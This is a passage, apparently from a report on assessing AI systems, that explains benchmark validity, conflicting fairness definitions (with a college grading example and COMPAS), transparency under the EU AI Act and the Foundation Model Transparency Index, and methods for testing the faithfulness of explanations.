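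The team solved most of the problem by comparing each new story with the average of each group. This worked far better for the analysts but scored substantially worse in NIST's tests. The scoring rules probably explain the difference. In 1998, NIST compared each of its target topics only with the group that matched it best, so a group of stray weather and sports reports did not lower a system's score unless it was the best match for a target topic.

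The definition also did not specify how broad a topic should be. One reader may want everything about brush fires in California, another a single fire, and a third the burning of one house. The correct answer in the evaluation depended on which event the annotators had started from, information that was unavailable to the systems. From 2004, the organisers allowed topics to overlap and to contain one another.

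Messina and colleagues write that the campaign stopped after three rounds. However, NIST's *Topic Detection and Tracking Evaluation* lists a pilot study in 1997 and an open evaluation every year from 1998 to 2004, and gives no reason why the campaign ended. There is better evidence that the evaluation did a different kind of harm by favouring a method its own developers had to abandon in practice.

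### Validity in language-model benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed benchmarks from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to find out how common such problems are today. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts read these, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

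| Weakness | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No definition of what the benchmark measures | 21.8% |
| A definition, but of a contested or unclear concept | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| Test items chosen at least partly because they were easy to obtain | 39.3% |
| Data reused from other benchmarks | 42.6% |
| No uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 84.0% |
| No evidence that the benchmark is valid | 46.6% |

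Models may already have been trained on reused data, which may also have been created for a different purpose. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Nearly every article had at least one weakness.

The percentages are approximate, because most articles had only one main reviewer. For 46 articles that two people reviewed, agreement was moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to these conferences, and those may be better or worse.

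Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the construct, state what it excludes, and measure its parts separately.
2. Keep other skills out of the score. If answers must follow a strict format, test separately whether the model can produce it.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task. An exam taken without calculators, for instance, contains convenient numbers, so it is a poor test of arithmetic with awkward ones.
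4. When reusing a dataset, explain its limits and what has changed.
5. Check whether models have already seen the items, and keep some of them secret.
6. Report uncertainty and compare models with statistical tests.
7. Analyse the errors to see whether they come from the construct or from something else.
8. Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure of the construct.

They apply the list to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They consider it a generally valid test of such problems because its items were newly written and its scope was clearly described. But models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests the models had seen some of the originals. The problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a high score is weaker evidence of logical reasoning in general.

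Bean and colleagues examined how researchers design benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined the results of 53 models they ran on 56 benchmarks, which they grouped by the concept each was supposed to measure. If the benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, two bias benchmarks should rank the models in a similar order, and a bias benchmark should agree less with a reasoning benchmark.

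Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same capability. Some pairs of benchmarks agreed mainly because they had the same format, such as multiple choice.

BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups, is the clearest example of a benchmark that may not measure what its label says. Companies often report accuracy on BBQ as their only measure of bias when they release a model. But models' rankings on BBQ were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks, so a model may improve on BBQ by reasoning better without becoming less biased.

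Weak agreement between benchmarks does not show which one is flawed. Two bias benchmarks may both be sound but measure different things that people call bias. A buyer therefore has to read the definitions before comparing the scores, but about a fifth of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review give no definition.

### Fairness from concept to score

Suppose a college is considering using software to predict which students will fail a course. Students flagged by the software would have to repeat an introductory class. The college tests the software on last year's students, all of whom took the course. Half of the evening students and 20% of the day students failed. These failure rates are called base rates.

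| | Evening students | Day students |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failed the course | 500 | 200 |
| Failed and were flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Passed but were flagged | 50 | 80 |
| Recall (share of failing students flagged) | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate (share of passing students flagged) | 10% | 10% |
| Precision (share of flags that were correct) | 400/450 = 89% | 160/240 = 67% |
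| Share of all students flagged | 45% | 24% |

The college has to turn the broad concept of fairness into a precise definition. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) sets out several that researchers use. Error-rate balance requires the software to make both kinds of error equally often in each group, and here the gap is zero. Predictive parity requires a flag to be equally likely to be correct in each group, and here the gap is 22 percentage points. Statistical parity requires the software to flag the same share of each group, and here the gap is 21 percentage points.

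A day student could object that one in three flags in her group is wrong, compared with one in nine among evening students. The college could reply that students who would pass have the same 10% risk of being held back in either group. Both statements are true, and both describe a reasonable meaning of fairness. Statistical parity is harder to defend here, since even perfect software would flag 50% of evening students and 20% of day students. It makes more sense in hiring or admissions, where the law may require equal shares.

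All these definitions compare groups. Individual fairness instead requires that similar people be treated similarly. The college would then have to decide whether two students with the same grades are similar if one of them also works 30 hours a week.

The instrument, which consists of last year's records and a program that calculates the rates, can also be invalid. If evening students fail more often because they sit the exam after a day's work, the records partly measure the effect of the timetable. Group labels are easy to obtain in this example, but race and gender are contested categories, and Jacobs and Wallach advise letting people report their own. Guessing them from other data is likely to cause further harm.

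A chatbot that writes references for students produces no flags to count, so the college would need another definition. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) notes that what counts as unfair in such outputs depends on the context. It also covers whether a measure is feasible and usable, since a sound measure helps little if nobody has the resources to apply it.

### Why the definitions conflict

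The college cannot remove the conflict by adjusting the software, because the quantities in the table depend on one another. Chouldechova gives the relationship, in which p is the base rate:

false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

If precision and recall are the same in both groups, the false-positive rate depends only on p / (1 − p), which is 1 for evening students and 0.25 for day students. Passing students would therefore be wrongly flagged four times as often in the evening group as in the day group.

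The college could reach equal precision in two ways while keeping recall at 80%:

| Version | Precision, evening / day | False-positive rate, evening / day |
|---|---|---|
| Original software | 89% / 67% | 10% / 10% |
| Fewer wrong flags for day students | 89% / 89% | 10% / 2.5% |
| More wrong flags for evening students | 67% / 67% | 40% / 10% |

The version with fewer wrong flags would require better predictions for day students, since simply flagging fewer of them would normally miss more who fail. The version with more wrong flags for evening students also meets the definition, but it helps nobody and holds back 150 more students who would have passed, so a gap of zero does not show that a change has made anyone better off.

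A dispute about COMPAS involved the same conflict. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants supports both findings. The recorded rate of reoffending was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool with equal precision for both groups could not also have had equal error rates.

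Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a general result for systems that assign each person a probability. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration: among people in each group who receive a score of, say, 30%, 30% turn out to have the predicted property.
- Balance for positives: people who have the property receive the same average score in both groups.
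- Balance for negatives: people who do not have it also receive the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the system predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate. Meeting them approximately requires coming close to one of these cases. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so a human judge would face the same conflict.

Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend a definition. Whoever sets the rule, whether a college or the committee drafting a European standard on bias, has to decide which equality matters most and how large a gap to tolerate in the others. A good starting point is what happens when a student is flagged. If a flagged student loses a term, wrong flags deserve the most attention. When precision is 89% for both groups, evening students who would have passed lose 0.1 terms on average and day students lose 0.025. If a flag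 brings free tutoring instead, the greater harm is to failing students whom the software misses. The college can also move the evening exam, which might bring the base rates closer together.

### Scores and deliberation

Some critics argue that people should judge ethical properties through discussion, because scoring them settles a moral question without involving the people affected. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this view in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*. They reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found that the research often favoured technical precision over social and ethical considerations, and that those with the power to define trustworthiness shaped what it meant.

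Jacobs and Wallach share part of this concern. They argue that the COMPAS dispute was about values, and that expressing it in mathematics made it harder for the people affected to take part. Comparing rates also leaves out much of what philosophers mean by fairness. It might capture one or two of the four accounts of equal opportunity that Jacobs and Wallach mention. For example, error rates would not show whether the college held students back without a hearing.

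In contrast, Perrier (2025) argues in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that authorities cannot enforce ethical requirements unless they express them as numbers or at least as ranks. This claim is too broad, since a college can enforce a right to a hearing by checking whether each student had one. But many requirements concern how often something happens, which discussion alone cannot establish. A committee of students and teachers could not sensibly choose between the versions of the software without knowing that one would hold back 40% of the evening students who were going to pass.

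Wallach and colleagues separate defining a property from measuring it. The committee can therefore debate what fairness should mean and how large a gap is acceptable, and an evaluator can then measure the gap. This answers much of the objection, though people may still treat the measured part as the whole. Jacobs and Wallach warn that organisations may adopt a system without further scrutiny once someone has labelled it fair. Publishing the definition with the score helps, because students can then see that "no gap" covers the software's errors but not the exam timetable.

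## Assessing transparency

A fairness score helps the college's students only if they can find it, understand it and rely on it. The same applies to other information about a system, such as its training data and its limits. To assess transparency, an evaluator therefore has to check whether the supplier disclosed the information, whether the intended readers can use it, and whether it is true.

Suppose the supplier of the college's software states in its instructions that 67% of flags were correct for day students last year. A reviewer can quickly confirm that the figure is there by checking the instructions against a list of required items. To find out whether tutors can use the figure, an evaluator could ask 20 tutors who have read the instructions how likely a flagged day student is to pass anyway. If only 11 answer "about one in three", the other nine cannot use it. To check whether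 the figure is true, the evaluator needs the software and last year's records to recalculate it.

| Check | Evidence | What a document review can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The documents and a list of required items | Nearly everything, if the search is thorough |
| Usability | Tests in which the intended readers use the information | Obvious faults, such as a missing unit or the wrong language |
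| Truth | The system, its data and logs, or the company's records | Only contradictions between statements |

### Documents and notices under the AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, distinguishes providers, which develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, which use it. The documents about a system vary depending on who receives them.

Technical documentation is mainly for authorities. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that providers of high-risk systems must include at least the elements listed in Annex IV of the Act, such as a description of the system and its development, the data, the test procedures and results, and the risk management. High-risk systems must also record logs automatically, and these must be kept for at least six months, so an auditor can compare the documentation with what the system did.

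Instructions for use are for deployers. The European Commission's *Article 13* gives the text of this duty, which does not apply yet. The instructions have to include:

- the provider's identity and the system's intended purpose
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity found in testing, with the metrics and any circumstances that could change them
- known or foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse
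- measures for human oversight, and help with interpreting the output
- changes to the system that the provider planned in advance
- the computing resources, expected lifetime and maintenance
- where relevant, how to collect and read the logs

The article covers all three checks because it requires the information to be complete, comprehensible to deployers and correct. Providers have to report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", so a reviewer who finds no such figures must judge whether the system needed them.

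Developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have to publish a summary of their training data. The EU's AI Office has written a template for it. A novelist can use the summary to see what kinds of sources a developer lists, but not to check whether the list is complete.

Many developers also publish model cards and system cards, which describe a model or a whole product and usually include test results, but a card can leave out basic facts. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that six of 13 companies earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, although many companies publish a card or technical report.

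Article 50 requires notices for people who encounter an AI system or its output. According to the European Commission, providers must make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Deployers must tell people about deepfakes, about tools that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data, and about AI-written texts on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed them. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds that notices must be clear and accessible and appear no later than the first interaction or exposure.

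A tester can check much of this without the company's help, by opening a chat to see when the notice appears or running detection software on a generated picture. To find out whether users noticed the notice, the tester can ask them afterwards whether they had been talking to a person. The exception for reviewed texts is harder to check. If a news site publishes an AI-written article without a notice, only the newsroom's records can show whether an editor reviewed it.

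### A taxonomy and a scale

Two international standards help evaluators decide what to look for. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) sorts the information into four levels:

- context, such as labour practices and effects on the environment
- the system, such as its intended purposes, limitations and precluded uses
- the model, such as the type of technology and the computing it required
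- the datasets, such as their origin, biases and preparation

A taxonomy's common terms help a buyer see that one supplier lists precluded uses and another does not, but they do not measure the quality of the suppliers' answers.

IEEE 7001, a standard from an international engineering association, sets grades for transparency. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which defines transparency as the transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of a system's behaviour, and in a form meaningful to the recipient. The draft grades a system from 0 to 5 separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The table summarises two of the scales as they apply to robots.

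| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that explains how the robot will behave | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive simulation | A dated log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | The same log in a standard format, with the robot's main decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
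| 5 | Not defined | Tools for displaying the log |

The levels for investigators build on one another, but those for users do not, so a robot can offer users a simulation without a manual. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to say only that a system complies, and want the result reported for each group.

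One example is RoboTED, an imaginary teddy bear with cameras and a chatbot. It reaches transparency levels 1 and 2 for users, level 1 for the public, and level 2 for the other three groups. Its public rating depends on it announcing that it is a robot each time it starts or wakes. A second child who joins the game later would miss the announcement, and checking only that the feature exists would not reveal this.

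The definition of transparency requires honesty, but a system meets each level if the required feature is demonstrably present. For example, RoboTED's manual shows parents how to check that the toy has deleted personal data. An assessor can give credit for these instructions without checking whether the toy has deleted the data.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known attempt to score companies is an annual index, led by researchers at Stanford, of developers of foundation models, the large models on which others build products. The 2025 edition has 100 indicators, each worth one point: 34 on the resources used to build the model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which introduced the method, calls its indicators "concrete, specific, and decidable". For the 2025 edition, the researchers revised the indicators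 based on recent literature, changes in the industry and the earlier rounds, and had outside experts review them. Each indicator comes with a definition, notes on what satisfies it and a sample answer.

Of the 23 companies contacted for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), seven sent in reports. That was 30%, down from 74% a year earlier. The researchers compiled reports for six others from the companies' published material, with the help of an AI agent. On average, the agent found information that people had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information that people had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material, so people had to check its results. Even for the simplest of the three checks, a single search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a company has disclosed nothing.

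Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. As the first scores averaged about 31 points, this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.75, which is good agreement, though the scores still depend partly on judgement. The companies could then respond, and their corrections and additions raised the average by almost 10 points, about a quarter of the final figure.

### One indicator from question to point

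To earn the point for one of the indicators on resources, a company must disclose the type and amount of the main hardware used in the final training run. AI21 Labs reported about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% from Nvidia and 40% from Google, and named the processor models. This was enough to earn the point, though in 2024 the company had given exact numbers for each type.

Meta reported 7.38 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 processors. This discloses the type of processor but not the number, since 16,000 processors could have done the work in 19 days or 8,000 in 38 days. Meta therefore did not receive the point for hardware disclosure. A year earlier, it had reported using 16,000 processors for an older model.

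A document review can check Meta's reported hours against its other figures. The company gives the power of each processor as 700 watts and estimates training emissions at 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. At 0.7 kilowatts, 7.38 million hours would use about 5.2 million kilowatt-hours, which puts emissions at about 0.39 kg per kilowatt-hour. That is close to the average for US electricity, so the figures are consistent. But Meta probably calculated the emissions from the hours, in which case the figures would be consistent even if the hours were wrong. Confirming the hours would require records from the data centre.

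### Scores and changes

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who compiled the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | Researchers |
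| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | Researchers |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | Researchers |
| Average of all companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 | |

The scores cover flagship models from the first half of 2025, such as Claude 4 and Llama 4, so they are a poor guide to what companies disclose about current models. Training data was among the weakest areas. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

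The index's average score fell by 17 points in a year, but this overstates how much more secretive companies became. Four companies were new to the index and averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell from about 55 to 49, but the questions had also become harder. The researchers wrote 55 new indicators, changed 36 and kept nine unchanged. Comparing companies' answers from year to year gives better evidence that some now disclose less. For example, OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

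Companies that compiled their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the others. Part of this gap exists because companies can include previously unpublished facts in their reports. On six indicators that depend on public material, such as a change log, these companies still led, but by a smaller margin (4.6 points to 3.5). This suggests they were also somewhat more open to begin with.

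### What the index leaves out

Every indicator has the same weight, so publishing terms of use, which all 13 companies did, earns as much as evaluating a model's risks before release and publishing the results, which only four did. Wan and colleagues also average each company's scores over 15 groups of indicators, so that a group of five counts as much as a group of twelve. This changes the ranking only slightly. The companies at the top and bottom stay where they are, but Amazon moves ahead of Google and Meta ahead of DeepSeek, so gaps of one or two points mean little.

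A company also earns a point for disclosing information, whatever that information shows. One that reports paying its data workers badly earns the same point as one that reports paying them well. A company can also earn a point by stating that it lacks a figure, such as its energy use, and naming the firm that has it. Wan and colleagues adopted this rule partly in response to conversations with companies, because a developer that rents its computers depends on the cloud provider for such figures. They also changed the scoring to address empty answers. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point with almost any clear description of what its model could do, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for.

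The researchers accept only official company sources, because press reports may be biased and the company may not have confirmed them. This protects companies from rumours, but a false official statement would earn the same point as a true one. The index also rewards companies that learn how to answer. Nearly all of IBM's answers follow the format of the sample answers, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on the effort a company puts in. The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, but the researchers say these partnerships did not affect the scoring.

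### Comparing documents with practice

In a 2025 study that Wan and colleagues cite, Wang, Huang and colleagues compared the commitments that 16 companies had made to the Biden administration with the evidence the companies published. One commitment was to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft. By the end of 2024, eleven of the companies had published nothing about their measures for doing this. They may still have kept the promise, since a company can have excellent security without describing it publicly. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their measures, some because the researchers had asked. To confirm that the measures work, someone would have to inspect or attack the systems.

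A claim is easier to check when it concerns something anyone can download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared 16 notable open releases with the official definition of open-source AI, which requires details of how the developer assembled the training data, and found that none included them. Calling such a model open source would therefore be wrong by that definition, even if anyone can download and run it. Full disclosure is possible, however, and the report also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released a model's weights, data and training code.

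### Trade secrets and security

Companies often cite secrecy when they refuse to disclose information. In the 2025 index, Anthropic called the requested information proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google acknowledged withholding information for 30 and gave more specific reasons for some of them, saying that details of the training data could help attackers plant harmful material in it, and that figures on computing and architecture could reveal trade secrets or help others reverse-engineer the model.

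IBM earned all 34 points for resources, so a company can publish this kind of information and stay in business. But IBM put the cost of its model at about $10 million, and a company that has spent far more may have more to lose. The security argument also depends on the level of detail. A list of exact web addresses would help an attacker more than the share of the data in each language would. Wan and colleagues argue that companies can describe their protection against theft, in the detail the index asks for, with little or no loss of security. Anthropic and Google both provided this description. Copyright lawsuits give developers another reason to withhold their data sources.

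Privacy can also limit disclosure. If RoboTED explained its actions, the explanation might reveal something about the child who owns it. Winfield and colleagues recommend an ethical risk assessment to decide how much transparency each group needs.

Information withheld from the public for good reason may still be suitable to share with an auditor. Authorities can examine the technical documentation without publishing it, and the higher levels of IEEE 7001 may give safety certifiers access to source code and test materials. An auditor bound to secrecy could check Meta's hours against the data centre's records and publish only the conclusion. The public would then depend on the auditor's competence and independence, because it could not examine the evidence itself.

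## Assessing explainability

A student whom the college's software flags may know its error rates and still want to know why it flagged her. Explainability is the degree to which someone can give the reasons for a system's outputs in a form that people can use. An explanation can take several forms, shown here for an imaginary evening student, Ana:

| Kind of explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| Weights on inputs | Missed classes counted most, then her last grade, then her hours of paid work |
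| Simpler model | A short decision tree that agrees with the software for most students like her |
| Rule | The software flags evening students who missed more than eight classes |
| Similar examples | Three past students with nearly the same record, all of whom failed |
| Counterfactual | With four fewer missed classes, she would not have received a flag |
| Written reasoning | The steps a language model writes down before it gives its answer |

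Some explanations give each input a weight for how much it affected the system's output. For a picture, these weights form a saliency map, which highlights the areas that mattered most. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) describes LIME, a popular method that makes many altered copies of one input, records the system's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the explanation, and they hold only for inputs close to the original.

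### The missing reference

An evaluator can check the software's prediction that Ana is at risk of failing by waiting to see whether she fails, but there is no similar outcome to check its explanation against. An experienced tutor knows why students fail, but not what the software relied on. If the tutor expects missed classes to matter and the explanation names Ana's postcode, the explanation may be wrong, or it may accurately describe software that relies on the wrong information.

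*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a network that recognises a car in a photograph. If the network relied on the road, a correct saliency map would highlight the road, but an evaluator comparing the map with a human-drawn box around the car would mark it as wrong. Researchers therefore distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is whether it looks right to people, from its faithfulness, which is whether it reflects what produced the output.

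### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by how close they come to real use.

| Level | Who takes part | Example for the college |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users doing the real task | Tutors decide which students need help, with and without explanations |
| Human-grounded | Lay people doing a simplified task | Volunteers read an explanation and predict whether the software will flag the student |
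| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program calculates a proxy, such as the number of features in the explanation |

For the application-grounded test, Doshi-Velez and Kim also want the software's explanations compared with ones written by people. If a colleague's two-sentence note helps tutors more than the software's bar chart does, the chart is a poor explanation, even if it is better than none.

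In the volunteers' task, called forward simulation, they predict what the software will do, whether or not it is right, so the test separates the quality of the explanation from the quality of the software. In a related task, they say what would have to change for the software to give a different result. Volunteers are cheaper and easier to find than tutors but may lack the knowledge that tutors bring to an explanation.

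Proxies cost the least and are by far the easiest to repeat. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. For example, the length of a decision tree is a reasonable proxy if experiments have shown that people follow short trees better than long ones. Without such evidence, a model that scores better on the proxy may be no easier for people to understand.

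### The deletion test

Most proxies for faithfulness assume that if a feature was important, the output should change when the evaluator removes it. Suppose the software uses 20 features and gives Ana a 0.90 chance of failing, and the explanation names missed classes, last grade and paid work as the most important features.

1. The evaluator replaces those three features with neutral values and runs the software again. The confidence falls to 0.40.
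2. The evaluator restores them and replaces three features chosen at random instead. The confidence falls to 0.82.
3. The evaluator compares the two drops, which are 0.50 and 0.08.

The named features lowered the confidence by 0.42 more than the random ones, which supports the explanation. But a single random draw is an unreliable baseline, because three features drawn from 20 will include at least one of the named three about 40% of the time. The evaluator should average over many draws and many students.

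The result also does not show that the explanation ranked the three features correctly. To test the ranking, the evaluator removes the features one at a time, starting with the one ranked most important, and plots the model's confidence. If confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.60, 0.45 and 0.40, the average along the curve is 0.57. If removing the same features in another order gives 0.85, 0.65 and 0.40, the average is 0.72. A lower average indicates a better ranking, because confidence falls sooner when the features that matter most are removed first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends plotting a random order on the same graph.

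Petsiuk and colleagues paired deletion with insertion, which starts from a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first. If the explanation is good, the model's confidence rises quickly. Researchers still use both. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve to get one score.

### Unnatural inputs

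Software built for 20 features can't run on 17, so "removing" a feature means giving it another value. Zero is a poor choice for Ana because it gives her perfect attendance and the worst possible last grade. Hardly any real student has both, so the software never learned what to predict for such a student, and the fall to 0.40 may be due to this unrealistic combination. The same problem occurs with images. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may mistake an oval patch of pixels on a blank background for a balloon.

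Even for very simple software, the way feature values are replaced can determine which explanation is rated best. Suppose a risk score is 0.1 times the number of missed classes plus 0.5 times the number of failed tests, and Ana has missed eight classes and failed one test. Setting each feature to zero in turn lowers the score by 0.8 for missed classes and 0.5 for failed tests, so missed classes matter more by this test. If random noise averaging 0.5 is added to each feature instead, the score shifts on average by 0.05 for missed classes and 0.25 for failed tests, so failed tests matter more.

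Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that this happens with linear models in general. Replacing features with zero favours methods that multiply each weight by the feature's value, and replacing them with uniform noise favours methods that report the weight alone. They also ran the deletion test on more than 15 explanation methods for an image classifier, using over 2,000 pictures, and the methods' ranking depended heavily on the replacement. A developer could therefore pick the replacement that makes its own method look best. The insertion test gave steadier rankings, but methods earned 80% of their insertion score on pictures very unlike natural ones.

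*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises two well-known remedies. ROAR retrains the model on data with the same features deleted, so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. But this means testing a new model, which may have learned to get the same information from other features. ROAD fills the gaps with estimated values. Its developers also found that the shape of a gap can reveal the answer, as when a bird-shaped gap suggests that the image showed a bird.

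Some weaknesses would remain even if every altered input looked natural. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes that both tests check only the output, and a network may process an altered picture differently internally yet still produce the same output. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that researchers have built a deliberately absurd explanation method that outscored leading methods on existing metrics.

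*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) raises a deeper objection, that an explanation can pass a deletion test and still mislead. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is equally common at every age, but healthy blood pressure also rises with age. A reading of 130 might be normal at 60 and a warning sign at 40, so a good model uses the patient's age to interpret the reading. Deleting age makes the model worse, so an explanation that names age passes the test. But a doctor who reads that explanation may wrongly conclude that older patients are more likely to have the disease.

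In this example the explanation is faithful to the model, but the reader draws a wrong conclusion about the world from it. The same applies to discrimination. A hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be favouring one sex or correcting for the way sex distorts another feature, and the weight alone does not show which. Using a simpler model does not help, because even a linear model with two features would give age a weight.

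### Stability, simplicity and random weights

A stability test changes the input slightly and compares the explanations. If Ana had missed 13 classes instead of 12 and the software's confidence hardly changed, the order of the important features should hardly change either. Evaluators often measure how similar the two orders are with a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. They also have to check that the output stayed the same, since an explanation should change when the decision does. A stable explanation can still be mostly useless, for example if it names missed classes for every student.

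Simplicity is easy to calculate, for example by counting the features that carry 90% of the total weight. A list of three features is easier to read than a list of 20, but it can leave part of the result unexplained. After the evaluator removed the top three features, the software's confidence that Ana would fail was still 40%.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes a third check, which tests whether an explanation depends on the model at all. The evaluator replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recalculates the saliency map each time. The map should change, because the network has lost what it learned. Two of the methods tested, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps throughout. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter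 that outlines objects in a picture without any model.

Whether a method passes can depend on how the evaluator compares the maps. In maps from a method called Integrated Gradients, a bird remained visible after several of the model's layers were randomized, but the signs showing whether each pixel counted for or against the bird had changed. The method therefore fails if the evaluator ignores the signs and passes if the evaluator includes them. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that a method whose maps do depend on the model can still fail, for example because of the choice of task. Passing also proves little, because maps of random noise would change every time and so pass too.

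### Experiments with a known answer

Researchers can create a reference by controlling what a model can learn. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) made three training sets from 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first, a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, which made it useless. The third had no watermarks.

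Models trained with the useful watermark relied on it. Their AUROC, the chance of ranking a random dog above a random cat, fell from 0.92 on similar pictures to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark no longer helped tell dogs from cats. A good explanation method should therefore highlight the watermark much more for these models than for the others.

None of the five explanation methods tested reliably showed whether a model relied on the watermark. They highlighted it whenever it was in the picture, even for models that had never seen one in training. The watermark's presence accounted for at least 45% of the variation in the importance that the methods gave to that area, while whether it had been a useful clue in training accounted for at most 3%. A developer who saw the highlighted watermark would have been right to suspect the models trained with it as a useful clue, but only by luck.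 Measuring the models' performance on altered pictures detected the problem better. The experiment used one kind of network and a simple task, and it did not cover other forms of explanation, such as rules.

### Disagreement between methods

Without a reference to check an explanation against, developers often run several explanation methods and hope that the results agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

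The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common. Another, rank agreement, also requires each shared feature to be in the same position. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the 11 most important words.

Agreement was higher on the COMPAS data about reoffending, partly because of how it was measured. The researchers compared the top five features out of only seven, so any two lists share at least three, and two random lists share 3.6 on average, or 71%. Even so, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants.

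When data scientists were asked which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on, in 86% of responses they either chose out of habit, such as by picking a favourite method, or did not know.

Some explanation methods disagree because they answer different questions. For Ana's risk score, one method may correctly report that each failed test adds 0.5, and another that her missed classes added 0.8 in total. A single method can also give different explanations under different settings. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) warns that methods that agree may all be wrong. Clark's five methods, for example, agreed about the watermark. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that one explanation method could give different explanations for different types of model that made the same predictions.

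This freedom of choice is a problem when the explainer has an interest in the outcome. Haufe and colleagues point out that a provider that has to justify a decision could choose whichever explanation suits its interests.

### Effects on people's decisions

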